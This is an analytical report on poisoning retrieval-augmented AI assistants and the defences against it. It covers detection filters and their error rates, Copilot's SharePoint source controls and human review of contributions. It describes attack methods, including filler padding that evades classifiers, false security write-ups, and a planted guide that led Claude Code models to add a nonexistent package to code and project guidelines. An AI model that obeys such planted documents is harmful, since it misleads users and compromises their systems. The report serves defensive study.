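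A classifier can also learn to rely on an incidental feature of its training examples, such as length. Kumar and Sahaym trained one that caught every planted text in a medical collection. When they padded those texts with meaningless filler to match the length of the genuine documents, it missed 98.6% of them.

The classifier still had a good AUROC of 0.953. This common measure is the probability that the classifier rates a random planted document as more suspicious than a random genuine one. The order was mostly right, but the cut-off for rejecting a document was now in the wrong place. With a cut-off that rejected 5% of genuine documents, the classifier would have missed 32.1% of the planted ones. An organisation choosing a product should therefore ask for the share of planted documents it misses and the share of genuine ones it rejects, both at the cut-off the organisation will use. Those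 figures would still not cover an attacker who knows the classifier, since such an attacker got 97.7% of planted documents past this one.

### Why a check for instructions misses a false statement

In the payroll example, the genuine page and the colleague's false one both read like ordinary guidance to employees, and neither gives orders to a model, so a check for planted instructions would find nothing in either. To reject the false page, the check would need information about how payroll really handles changes, which a list of suspicious phrases does not contain. *TriShieldRAG* states that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures".

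The alternative is to compare the new document with others. Jin and colleagues do this on the theory that texts an attacker plants about the same question will resemble each other. Their software links each document to its most similar neighbours, keeps only the unusually strong links, and flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to each other. Removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%.

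The method works on false statements as well as instructions because it doesn't depend on understanding what a document claims. But it can't detect one or two planted pages. Attackers who used fewer or less similar documents could largely avoid detection, though their attacks then succeeded less often. Jin and colleagues found that wrongly removing documents did little harm, because other documents contained the same information. In a company with only one page on each policy, no other document would fill the gap.

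Patil's software extracts each amount or percentage from a collection of documents, works out what it refers to, and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the collection. He tested it on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority. In a typical attack, somebody with editing rights changes the amount of a tax deduction. Comparing vectors barely detects this, because a vector mostly reflects the subject of a passage. Two versions of a passage whose figures differed by $50,000 had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1. Patil's software caught all 430 altered figures he generated, while a check based on similarity missed about 82%.

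These results come from favourable conditions. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places, so there was always something to compare them with. When he simulated an attacker who knew how the software worked and wrote numbers in forms it might not recognise, it caught 69.1%. It wrongly rejected none of 100 genuine passages, but those came from Wikipedia and contained no figures of the kind it checks. The important test is on genuine updates, because next year's correct deduction also contradicts every existing copy. Patil handles this with a calendar of when agencies normally announce changes. Few companies could write such a calendar for all their policies, and a contradiction between two pages does not show which is wrong.

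Provenance rules judge a document by its source rather than its content. They might accept only documents with a valid digital signature, or send anything about pay to a person unless the payroll team wrote it. Many organisations use human review for such cases, though it has its own costs and success rates. Provenance rules can stop outsiders, but as Patil points out, an insider with the right to sign a document can sign a false one. The rules also depend on correct labels. In the *TriShieldRAG* experiments, the planted texts carried a label that marked them as poisoned, which lowered their trust score. The researchers concede that this is unrealistic, since a system that could label planted documents would hardly need the rest of the defence.

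### How many genuine documents the checks reject

Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of the 21 evaluations they examined do not report the rate of wrong rejections at the cut-off in use. They therefore measured this rate for seven existing filters on four collections of general, medical, financial and legal documents.

| What the filter rejects | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|
| Text with unnatural wording | 0.3% |
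| Identical or nearly identical texts | 3.9% |
| Tight groups of passages (RAGDefender) | 5.7% |
| Passages with an abrupt change of style, or an unusual similarity to the question (RAGuard) | 9.8% |
| Passages whose vectors differ from genuine ones in unusual directions | 10.3% |
| Clusters of similar passages (TrustRAG, first stage) | 24.4% |
| Passages that contradict one another | 42.0% |

Most of these filters act on passages that the search has already retrieved, so the rates would differ for an entry check that sees every new document, but they still give an idea of the range. A company that adds 40 pages a day would lose about 4 at a rate of 10% and about 17 at 42%.

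The filter with the lowest rate is nearly useless here because it missed every PoisonedRAG text on Natural Questions. The filter with the highest rate comes closest to checking whether a statement is true. It rejects contradictions, but genuine documents contradict each other, or seem to, often enough that this removes a great deal of good material. A contradiction is probably more useful as a reason to check with the page's owner than as a reason to block the page.

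Published error rates may not hold for another collection. The filter that rejected 10.3% of genuine documents had a cut-off designed to reject 1%. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced RAGDefender, reports one result in which the defence missed 3% of planted passages and rejected no genuine ones, whereas Kumar and Sahaym measured a wrong-rejection rate of 5.7%. An organisation can easily measure its own wrong-rejection rate by running a proposed check over documents it already trusts, such as last year's approved policies, and counting the rejections.

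### Poisoned Playbooks: false claims that nothing contradicts

The runbook assistant had good evidence of what had gone wrong. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested AI security agents, which often had no such evidence. These agents look for weaknesses in software and rely on public write-ups by other researchers. Anyone can publish a write-up, and there may be few others to compare it with when a weakness is newly discovered.

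Park and colleagues built an agent that searches 8,651 security write-ups. They tested it on 11 practice challenges (deliberately vulnerable programs) and 11 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they spent 30 to 60 minutes writing a single false write-up. Most of these made a false claim about how software behaves when it runs, for example that a built-in protection blocks the attack. They contained no instructions to the model, so a check for planted instructions would have found nothing. The researchers counted a false claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on it.

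On the real vulnerabilities, the results for Claude Opus 4.6 split cleanly:

- It rejected the false claim for all three well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021.
- It adopted the false claim for seven of the eight vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended.
- It rejected the claim about the eighth, in the database software Redis, because it knew enough about how Redis works. An earlier model had adopted that one.

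Park and colleagues also tried GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on the practice challenges, with correct write-ups withheld. Both adopted the false claim in all nine challenges they attempted, and Claude did so in all five of its challenges. These models are much more capable than the 14-billion-parameter one that refused to delete a namespace. The two studies used different models, tasks and planted documents, so their results can't be compared directly. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat the 20 refusals as evidence that models can resist planted documents without other safeguards.

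Park and colleagues explain their results by what the agent can check. If the code in front of it refutes a claim, the agent rejects the claim. If only general knowledge could refute it, the outcome depends on the model. If the claim depends on how software the agent cannot inspect behaves, the agent adopts it. This explanation fits the well-documented vulnerabilities, but the researchers assigned real vulnerabilities to these categories partly according to whether the agent had adopted the claim, so the categories are better at describing the results than predicting them.

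When the researchers handed the models the write-up for one practice challenge, all three accepted its false claim. In the full test, the agent found the write-up by searching and could work on the challenge with its tools, and it rejected the claim because the code contradicted it. The scheme nevertheless lists this challenge among the cases that supposedly depend on behaviour the agent can't observe.

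A payroll assistant, like the agent with a new vulnerability, has little to check a false page against. Both remedies that Park and colleagues tried depend on better evidence being available. Telling the agent to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones reduced adoption on five challenges from 100% to zero or close to it, because the agent could fall back on the source code. Having it compare several sources helped when correct ones existed. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the remedy, for example by planting several write-ups that agree.

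At best, the instruction to verify would lead the payroll assistant to answer that the procedure is unconfirmed. That would protect the employee's salary but leave her question unanswered. Park and colleagues consider limiting an agent to established, trusted sources the strongest practical defence, but they note that for a new vulnerability, the agent is useful only because it can read what people published this week.

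## Limiting which sources the assistant may use: Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues changed Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers with one shared file. An organisation that cannot vouch for every document can still influence which ones Copilot relies on. Administrators can do this with three controls for SharePoint sites, the separate areas in which teams keep their files. Restricted SharePoint Search is an allow list of up to 100 sites. Restricted Content Discovery is a deny list that administrators build site by site. Authoritative Sites, new in May 2026, ranks content from marked sites higher without excluding other sites.

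Microsoft designed both lists to stop oversharing, in which Copilot shows an employee a document that she has permission to open but was not meant to find. A planted page is a different problem because its author wants employees to find it, and the lists stop it only if it is on a site they exclude. Microsoft will switch off the allow list, which excludes more sites than the other, on 31 January 2027.

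### The allow list: Restricted SharePoint Search

*Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (Berry, 2024), an analyst note from the research firm Directions on Microsoft, reports that some early customers found Copilot returned sensitive files that nobody had restricted properly. Microsoft introduced the allow list in March 2024 so that companies could keep using Copilot while they corrected their permissions.

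An administrator turns on Restricted SharePoint Search for the whole organisation and lists the only sites that Copilot and organisation-wide search may use. The control takes effect within an hour, according to Microsoft's documentation, *Restricted SharePoint Search*. Topedia Blog's *Restricted SharePoint Search will be retired in SharePoint Online* explains that sites staff create later are also left out until an administrator adds them. Everyone can still open the same files as before.

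Microsoft illustrates this with an invented marketing specialist, Alex, who can open a budgeting site because its owner never set proper permissions. Copilot uses the site to answer his question about budgets until the allow list is turned on. If the site held a false payroll page instead of a confidential budget, the allow list would keep that out of Alex's answers too, without anyone having to recognise it as false. This is an advantage over the entry checks in the previous section.

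However, Microsoft lets some content through so that people can still find their own work:

- the user's emails, chats and calendars, and files in OneDrive, Microsoft's personal storage service
- files that somebody shared directly with the user
- files from sites the user often visits
- files the user has viewed, edited or created

Microsoft limits Copilot to the 2,000 most recent items in total, not counting emails, chats, calendars and OneDrive files. This limit does little to stop an attacker, because a planted file is usually recent.

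The exception for shared files matters most, because the attacker in the ConfusedPilot tests also relied on sharing. If the colleague in the payroll example shares her false page with named people, it gets past the allow list for each of them. Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether a link that works for the whole company counts as direct sharing. If it doesn't, the allow list limits the attack to the people she shares the page with individually, which is a real gain in a company of several thousand.

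The exceptions also make poisoning harder to detect. Each employee's history affects which files are exempt from the list, so two people who ask the same question may get answers from different files. An auditor who uses her own Microsoft 365 account to ask about bank details may see the correct answer, while the employees who received the planted file see the false one.

One line in Microsoft's documentation also lists "sites that users already have permissions to" among the sources that remain available. Taken literally, this would leave nearly everything available. The detailed list of exceptions omits it and the example of Alex contradicts it, so it is probably a mistake. An administrator can check by searching for a harmless test file on an unlisted site.

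The allow list can cover many more than 100 sites, because a hub (a main site with other sites attached to it) counts as one site but adds every attached site to the list. In Microsoft's example, an HR hub adds eight others. Microsoft advises administrators to choose from their 100 most widely used sites and to check the permissions on each. A widely used site may have many editors, so a company worried about poisoning needs to check who can write to it as well as who can read it.

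### The deny list: Restricted Content Discovery

Restricted Content Discovery, generally available since May 2025, has the opposite default. Copilot can use any site, including a new one, until an administrator blocks that site.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* explains that when an administrator restricts a site, SharePoint has to find and reindex every file on it, adding a flag that makes Copilot ignore the file. The files stay in the index so that legal searches and other compliance tools can still find them. Reindexing can make the change slow, and Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that it may take more than a week on sites with over 500,000 items. Lifting the restriction requires much the same reindexing, so a mistake on a very large site could also take a week to undo.

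The deny list covers organisation-wide search and Copilot's own searches. It does not affect searches from within a listed site, or requests about a document that the user already has open, such as a summary in Word. Administrators cannot apply it to OneDrive, so it cannot hide a planted file that an attacker keeps there.

Office 365 for IT Pros describes the block as covering agents, the specialised assistants that staff can build on top of Copilot. However, *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) reports a small test, with one organisation's system and two documents, in which Copilot Chat and Copilot Search found nothing on a denied site but a custom agent still returned the file.

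Until the summer of 2026, a denied file could still appear for a user who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would stop this and remove Copilot's buttons and menus from denied sites. It expected to finish in July, but in a 4 August update, Microsoft (2026) moved the completion date to late September.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) predicts that the change won't have a dramatic effect, because it removes only a corner case. That seems right for confidential files, but the change matters more for planted ones, because an attacker could previously have got a file on a denied site into a colleague's answers by persuading him to open it.

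The change also has a drawback for a company that denies Copilot access to its payroll site to protect salary data. An employee who has recently read the official page on bank details can no longer get it from Copilot.

A deny list is a weak defence against planted pages because administrators have to know in advance which sites to exclude. The false payroll page may be on an ordinary team site that nobody had reason to suspect. Once somebody discovers the page, deleting it is more precise than denying the whole site, and probably quicker.

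The list would be more useful for sites where almost anyone can write and few people look for official guidance, such as a shared area for drafts. An administrator would need to count editors to find these sites. Microsoft instead recommends using its data access governance reports to choose sites, since its aim is to find those most at risk of oversharing.

Delegation is also better suited to preventing oversharing than poisoning. In March 2026, Microsoft's *SharePoint Advanced Management* (2026) announced a preview that lets site administrators switch the restriction on or off themselves. Delegation is off by default. Once a company enables it, it applies to all site administrators. They must give a reason for each change, and the audit log records both.

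This makes sense for confidential sites, whose administrators presumably want them hidden. But if a company has denied a site because it doesn't trust what people post there, it should not let that site's administrators lift the restriction.

### Ranking: Authoritative Sites

Copies of a document tend to spread through a company as people save attachments or upload old versions elsewhere. Until May 2026, Copilot had no way to prefer the official copy, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026). On 14 May, Microsoft (2026) announced that administrators could mark trusted sites, and suggested HR, legal and communications sites as examples. Copilot Chat and Copilot Search give priority to content from those sites. Marking a site does not change permissions, and unmarked content remains available.

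An administrator can mark up to 100 sites, but not individual pages or anyone's OneDrive. Microsoft says a change can take up to 72 hours to take effect, although Office 365 for IT Pros reports that a few hours were enough. At first, administrators had to use PowerShell, a command-line tool. Topedia Blog's *Authoritative SharePoint sites can now be defined* (2026) reports that by 1 November they could also use the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Only a global administrator, the most powerful role, can make changes there, but a SharePoint administrator can still use PowerShell. Only users with a paid Copilot licence benefit.

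In the payroll example, the company would mark the payroll team's site, which would move the correct page up the results but leave the false page in them. How much this helps depends on how many correct passages the payroll team has written. If the assistant reads five passages and only one comes from payroll, an attacker can still fill the other four places. In Zou and colleagues' tests, four false passages and one correct one usually produced the false answer.

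Those tests included no marked sources, and Microsoft does not disclose how strongly Copilot favours marked content when it writes an answer. The protection could be much better than the tests suggest, but only on subjects that payroll has written about.

Copilot Search labels marked results "From your organization", which may also help readers tell sources apart. Asböck's *Authoritative Sites in SharePoint* describes a test in which the label appeared in Copilot Search but not in Copilot Chat, where readers get a written answer and most need to know what it is based on. The wording isn't ideal either, because a colleague's unofficial page also comes from the organisation.

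### When an authoritative site has many editors

SharePoint marks whole sites, regardless of who writes on them. Asböck points out that everything on a marked site counts as trusted, even false information that someone adds. If an attacker can edit the site, the page they plant ranks higher and carries an official label, which makes the attack easier than before the site was marked.

The risk grows quickly with the number of editors. Suppose each editor has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of planting something, or of losing control of their account to somebody who does. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such event among *n* editors is

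1 − 0.999^*n*

This comes to 0.3% a year for a payroll site with three editors and 18% for a communications site with 200. If a company marks all 100 sites it is allowed and each has 20 editors of its own, the yearly risk is 86%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the true rate could be far lower. But marking a site with 200 editors carries roughly 60 times the risk of marking one with three, unless the true rate is so high that both are almost certain to have a problem.

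This is a reason to mark only a small number of sites with few editors. A company may have to move its official guidance to a new site first, since the mark applies to whole sites and many teams keep drafts, minutes and policies together. Microsoft tells administrators to review the list regularly and remove sites that are outdated or no longer official. They could also check for new editors during that review.

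The allow list has the same weakness, because it also admits everything on a listed site. The table covers five places where the colleague might put her false page, assuming that the employee who asks about bank details can open it. The entries are inferred from Microsoft's descriptions of the controls, not from tests.

| Where the false page is | Allow list | Deny list | Authoritative Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
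| An established team site that the employee has never visited | Excluded, unless an administrator listed the site | Available, unless an administrator denied the site | Available, but official pages on the subject rank higher |
| A site created last week | Excluded until an administrator adds it | Available until an administrator denies it | Available, without the label |
| The colleague's OneDrive, shared with the employee by name | Available | Available; the control does not cover OneDrive | Available; administrators cannot mark OneDrive |
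| An email to the employee | Available | Available; the control covers only SharePoint sites | Available, without the label |
| The payroll site itself | Available if the site is on the list | Available unless the site is denied, which also hides the correct page | Available, with higher ranking and the official label |

None of the controls stops Copilot from using a false page that somebody shares by name or sends by email. A later section covers a separate measure, keeping outside email apart from internal sources. Of the controls in the table, only the allow list has a safe default for a site that nobody has assessed.

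### What a narrower set of sources costs

Microsoft warns that the allow list gives Copilot less information to draw on, which may make its answers less accurate and complete. The list also affects organisation-wide search for staff who don't use Copilot, and other Microsoft products that rely on the same search. Microsoft also warns that overusing the deny list can lead to "inaccurate or incomplete results" and worse performance in search, SharePoint and Copilot.

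Microsoft gives no figures for how many answers become worse under either list. The exceptions to the allow list suggest that answers about unfamiliar material would be the ones affected. Copilot can still use an employee's own team's files and anything she has recently used, but not unlisted material that is new to her, such as another department's travel rules. That is a substantial loss, because people most need an assistant when they don't know where to look.

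An allow list that excludes old copies of documents but keeps the current ones can also correct some wrong answers. Microsoft's *SharePoint Is Becoming the Knowledge Platform for Copilot* (2026), a post by one of its employees, warns that outdated policies and duplicate documents can lead a powerful model to give polished but unreliable answers. Experiments on outdated documents by Ahmed and colleagues support this.

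Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a month that Copilot could answer from the full collection. For 80 of them, the only correct source is on an unlisted site. For another 30, Copilot currently gives a wrong answer because of an old copy on an unlisted site, although the correct page is on a listed one. The allow list would then stop Copilot from answering 80 questions correctly and fix at most 30 wrong answers.

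Those numbers are invented too, but a company could estimate its own by sampling real questions and recording which site holds the answer to each. Simply subtracting one number from the other would ignore the difference in harm. Most of the 80 employees would have to ask someone else, whereas one of the 30 might have sent her salary to the wrong account. However, Copilot may answer from a less suitable document instead of reporting that it lacks a source, in which case the list has replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

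A direct comparison would mean asking Copilot the same questions with the allow list on and then off. Microsoft has blocked new use of the list, so only companies that already use it can run this test, and they may not be able to turn it back on afterwards.

### The end of the allow list

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was retiring Restricted SharePoint Search, and it blocked new use from 31 July. Existing lists stop working after 31 January 2027, with no extensions or exceptions, and the commands for managing them stop working a month later. Microsoft says it is retiring the feature because Microsoft 365 now has more granular and scalable controls, and relying on them simplifies administration. It recommends using Restricted Content Discovery or another suitable control instead.

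Independent commentators have criticised the allow list. Office 365 for IT Pros called it "a horrible but expedient solution". According to *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (Berry, 2026), Microsoft always intended it to be temporary, and its 100-site limit and its effect on ordinary search made it unsuitable for large-scale use. Those are good reasons to replace it as a way of stopping oversharing, but the replacement is weaker against planted pages because it includes every site by default.

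A company could reproduce its allow list with denials. If it has 1,000 sites and allows 100, it would have to deny the other 900, and then deny every new site as staff create it. Five new sites a week would require about 260 more denials a year, and Copilot could use each new site until someone denied it. Microsoft's warning about overuse would apply to nearly all of the company's content. Few companies are likely to do this, so most will probably give Copilot many more sources than before.

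Berry adds that the move may require new licences, because the deny list is part of SharePoint Advanced Management, which is licensed separately. However, one paid Copilot licence is enough to qualify, and Topedia Blog reports that the allow list already required one. The cost should therefore be small for most affected companies.

Microsoft won't convert allow lists into deny lists automatically. If an administrator does nothing, sites hidden by the allow list may become discoverable when the list ends. In mid-January, the search boxes in SharePoint and OneDrive on the web will switch to Copilot Search, which can put a written summary with sources above the results, according to *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive* (2026), a guide by the Swedish consultant Mats Warnolf AB. Depending on their licence, some staff will therefore start to see these summaries about two weeks before the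 number of sources behind them may increase sharply.

Mats Warnolf AB describes the choice of authoritative sites as an editorial decision, which is useful because somebody has to decide which team is responsible for the official answer on each subject. For a company that now relies on the allow list, the current list is a convenient starting point but a poor final choice, because administrators probably selected those sites for being widely used and safe to read, not for having few editors.

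A narrower option is an agent that answers only from selected sources. Microsoft describes SharePoint agents that use chosen sites, libraries, folders or files and still respect each user's permissions. A payroll agent could use only the payroll team's pages, so the colleague would need write access to those pages to change its answers. This limits sources more precisely than a list of 100 sites, and it would not change Copilot's other answers.

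In Microsoft's new tool for building agents, which has been replacing the older method since mid-November 2026, the selection of sources is only a starting point, so whoever maintains the agent may be able to widen it later. Existing agents built with the older method won't move to the new tool automatically, and Microsoft plans to support them only through March 2027. Employees also have to know that the payroll agent exists, because ordinary Copilot answers the same question from the wider collection.

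Microsoft also offers a true access control, Restricted Access Control, which limits a site to named groups (Microsoft, 2026). It would keep the colleague off the payroll site if she weren't in one of those groups, but it would also stop other employees outside those groups from reading the payroll page. For guidance that everyone needs, it is better to use the ordinary arrangement, in which all staff can read the site and only its few maintainers can edit it. Marking the site as authoritative then helps the pages the maintainers write, and the colleague would need one of them to accept hers.

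## Reviewing contributions before publication: Context Hub and Wikipedia

The payroll site's few maintainers can refuse a colleague's change. An organisation can apply the same safeguard to pages that many people write if a person approves each contribution before others see it. A reviewer who knows how payroll works can reject a false page even when it contains no suspicious wording, which the automatic entry checks could not do.

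There is much better evidence on human review from Wikipedia than from Context Hub, a public store of programming documentation. Nobody has published a test of whether Context Hub's reviewers would catch a planted page. In 17 of Wikipedia's language editions, review kept a large share of bad edits from reaching readers and discouraged few contributors, though in one edition a typical edit waited nearly two weeks for approval.

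### What an approval rule has to settle

An organisation can let any employee propose a change, provided the team responsible for the subject approves it. Nobody should approve their own edit, because one dishonest employee or hijacked account could then publish a harmful change.

Approval should apply to a version of a page rather than to the page itself, so that readers keep seeing the old text until somebody approves the new one. Otherwise, the colleague can submit harmless text, wait for approval and then add her own address for bank details.

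Guidance can also become wrong without anyone editing it, so some approvals need an expiry date on which the owner has to confirm the page again. If the owner forgets and the page is removed, the assistant uses whatever else matches the question, perhaps the false page. If the page stays, the assistant may give outdated advice. A reasonable compromise is to keep the page and state in its text that it is overdue for review, although this is a weaker signal than the explicit end dates that worked for Ahmed and colleagues.

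Review before publication protects an assistant's users only if unapproved versions are kept out of the assistant's index. A wiki may show readers the approved text while the software that fills the index copies the latest draft. *RAG Poisoning in enterprise knowledge sources* (Gojsalić, 2024) gives a hypothetical example set in Confluence, a workplace wiki. A user with access to one page adds text to it, and the assistant later retrieves that text when an administrator asks a question. The example does not mention an approver. Gojsalić's company sells tests for such attacks, so the example is best read as an illustration of the risk.

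An administrator can test whether her company's assistant uses unapproved content in an afternoon, plus the time the index takes to update. She adds a harmless invented fact, such as the name of a meeting room that doesn't exist, to a new page awaiting approval, and a different one to an unapproved edit of an approved page. Once the index has updated, she asks the assistant about both from an ordinary employee's account. If its answers include either fact, the approval step protects only people who read the wiki directly. The test is worth repeating after product updates and whenever the company connects another source.

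### Context Hub: documentation from anyone, for coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software, often make mistakes with tools that appeared or changed after their training. Andrew Ng gives an example in *Context for Coding Agents*, his letter announcing Context Hub. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that calls an OpenAI model, it used an older interface, although OpenAI had been recommending a newer one for a year. Context Hub gives agents current documentation to read before they write code.

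Anyone may contribute to Context Hub, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* page. Contributors submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can inspect, discuss and then merge or refuse. Each later change to a document needs its own pull request, so in principle the maintainers approve every version. The whole store is public, so a developer can read exactly what the agent will read.

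Agents can also attach notes to a document, such as a workaround, and the project's description says these stay on the user's own machine. Ng hopes to go further, and in his next letter, *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, he asks whether coding agents should have a shared site for what they learn, like the one programmers use to answer each other's questions. If agents' notes ever reach other people's agents, somebody will have to review those too, and agents can write notes much faster than maintainers can read them.

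### The test with planted documentation

In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested what happens when the store contains a poisoned document, and reported the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. LAP is his own competing tool, which builds its documentation from official specifications and takes no community contributions. He therefore had a commercial reason to find fault, which he discloses.

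Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, a payment service. Each guide included an instruction to install an extra software package that did not exist, and another for the agent to add that package to the project's guidelines file, which later AI sessions and other developers would read.

He built the guides on his own machine, without adding anything to the public store, and had Context Hub's software serve them to the agent in the same form as real documents. The agent was Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, in increasing order of capability. LAP doesn't give their version numbers. Each model did each task ten times at each of four effort settings, for 240 runs, and a script searched the resulting files for the false package's name. Each row in the table covers 40 runs.

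| Model | Guide | Put the false package in the code | Put it in the project's guidelines | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Haiku | Stripe | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 35% | 58% | 48% |
| Opus | Plaid | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus | Stripe | 0% | 38% | 23% |

Haiku used the package every time and never mentioned anything odd. In some runs, Sonnet warned the user about the package but still added it to the project, so a warning in the reply doesn't guarantee that the files are clean. Opus never put the package in the code, but on the Stripe task it added the package to the guidelines in 15 of 40 runs.

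Higher effort settings helped only in some cases. Sonnet added the package to the code in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. With the Stripe guidelines, Opus did so more often at the higher settings, in 10 of 20 runs compared with 5 of 20 at the lower ones. The samples are small, but they don't support the idea that more reasoning reliably protects against a planted document.

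Shmueli's test favoured the attack because the agent had standing instructions always to consult Context Hub and to follow the set-up steps in the documentation. Developers may well give such instructions, since Ng recommends prompting agents to use the tool, but telling models to follow a document is known to make them more likely to follow incorrect ones.

LAP also overstates what the runs established about lasting damage, which is plausible but untested. It labels as proven the claim that developers who copy the project will inherit the false guideline and that the attack will repeat on their machines. Shmueli reset the project before each run, so no run tested whether a later session would read the altered guidelines and act on them. Nobody installed the package either, because it didn't exist. A real attacker would have to publish one under that name and wait for a developer to install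 it, which is a routine step.

### What the reviewers checked

All 240 runs start with the poisoned document already in the store, so they do not measure how often a maintainer would have merged it. Shmueli bases his criticism of the review on the project's public record, where he found that requests to add documentation were often merged within hours, some by core team members who had written them, while three requests that fixed security problems received no review.

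He was more careful in comments to the press than in his own post, where he asserts that no validation occurs at any stage. SC Media, summarising a report by The Register, quotes him as finding no evidence of automated scanning for commands or package names, though he "can't say for certain what happens internally". The cautious version is better, because a maintainer could read a short page carefully and still merge it quickly, and nobody has counted how many requests the maintainers refused or sent back.

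LAP also complains that the project had no security policy file and so no documented way to report a vulnerability. This looks doubtful, because Ecosyste.ms lists such a file in a copy of the project dated 20 March, the day Shmueli's audit began.

LAP quotes no reply from the maintainers. According to LAP, a detailed vulnerability report of 12 March went to a core team member, who never publicly acknowledged it. Shmueli did not submit his own findings as a pull request because other security contributions had gone unanswered, so the lack of response he describes concerns earlier reports, not his test.

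Context7 also supplies documentation to coding agents, and its operator, Upstash, responded much faster to a reported flaw. The service let anyone who registered a software library add instructions for AI assistants, which it passed on unfiltered. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the security firm Noma told Upstash about this on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and released a fix that filtered the instructions on 23 February. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. Readers or reviewers still have to catch statements in the documentation that are simply false.

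A reviewer can check in a few minutes whether Stripe's own documentation mentions the package in a guide like Shmueli's. Checking only that the package exists would have exposed his guides, but a real attacker would publish the package before submitting the guide. A reviewer should also question why a page about payments asks an agent to change the project's guidelines. According to LAP, Context Hub lets contributors label their own documents as official. LAP recommends that they prove control of the vendor's web domain instead. This would help a reviewer judge who wrote the page but, like other provenance rules, would not catch the real vendor's mistakes.

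Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a scan of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. The sites published 8,265 files for AI systems to read, and 120 of these files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names, and within an hour a machine that had run one of their packages contacted their server. An outsider who registers such a name can therefore control where an approved page leads without editing the page. This is a strong reason for approvals to expire, at least for pages that send people or software to an outside address.

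### Wikipedia: holding back edits from newcomers

Most Wikipedia editions publish every edit immediately and rely on volunteers to undo the bad ones. A minority use an extension called FlaggedRevs, which shows readers the latest approved version of an article. Edits by trusted contributors go live automatically. Edits by newcomers and people without accounts wait until a volunteer with review rights approves them, corrects them or restores the earlier text. Each edition decides who counts as trusted. The German edition promotes people automatically after at least 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

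Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, measured what happened when Wikipedia editions began reviewing edits before publication. Of the 24 editions that had done so, they studied the 17 with enough activity and usable records. For each, they compared monthly figures for the 12 months before the change with the 12 months after, allowing for its existing trend. The editions were not randomly assigned to use the system, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results. However, the 17 editions adopted it on different dates, which makes a shared outside cause less likely.

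An edit counted as bad if somebody later undid it. The number of bad edits visible to readers fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts and 1.76 for first-time editors with accounts. For returning editors, most of whose work the system publishes automatically, the fall was small and not statistically significant. Across all editors, the number fell by 1.27 standard deviations.

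Tran and colleagues divided each edition's monthly counts by that edition's own variation, so that German Wikipedia would not outweigh Macedonian. These figures therefore show how clean the drop was, but not its size as a percentage. If a count stays at 100 for a year, then drops to 90 and stays there for another year, the standard deviation over the two years is 5, and the drop is two standard deviations. A drop from 100 to zero is also two standard deviations. So 1.78 means that the count fell sharply and stayed down in nearly every edition, but it is compatible with almost any percentage. The researchers say the system hid "a large portion" of vandalism and other poor edits.

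Some of this is true by design, since an edit that a reviewer undoes before approving it never appears. The important finding is that reviewers did undo bad edits. The measure also excludes false statements that a reviewer approved and nobody ever caught.

### What happened to participation and quality

Prepublication review is often said to put people off because their contributions no longer appear at once. Edits by people without accounts did fall, by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues say this result is not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so it is significant. They found no immediate drop among first-time editors with accounts, and no statistically significant one among returning editors or overall.

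They also followed nearly two million newcomers who made their first edit within 90 days before or after the switch. Their model predicts that, before the switch, 67% of people who registered an account and had their first edit rejected would edit again within 60 days. Review lowered that rate by 2%. Having a first edit published was associated with a much bigger difference. The model's coefficients imply that newcomers with accounts had about 3.6 times the odds of returning if their first edit ever appeared. That doesn't prove that rejection drives people away, since people who write good first edits may be more motivated to begin with.

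The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a small loss of edits. The researchers estimated that their method would usually detect an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations or more. In a wiki with 400 edits a month and a standard deviation of 60, a loss of up to 24 edits a month, or 6%, could therefore go unnoticed. Few companies would give up review over such a loss, unless the missing edits were mostly corrections.

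Review did not make contributors more careful. The share of edits later undone stayed about the same for newcomers and everyone else. This may be partly because the software doesn't tell contributors whether a reviewer accepted or rejected their edit. A company could improve on this by requiring reviewers to give a one-line reason for each rejection.

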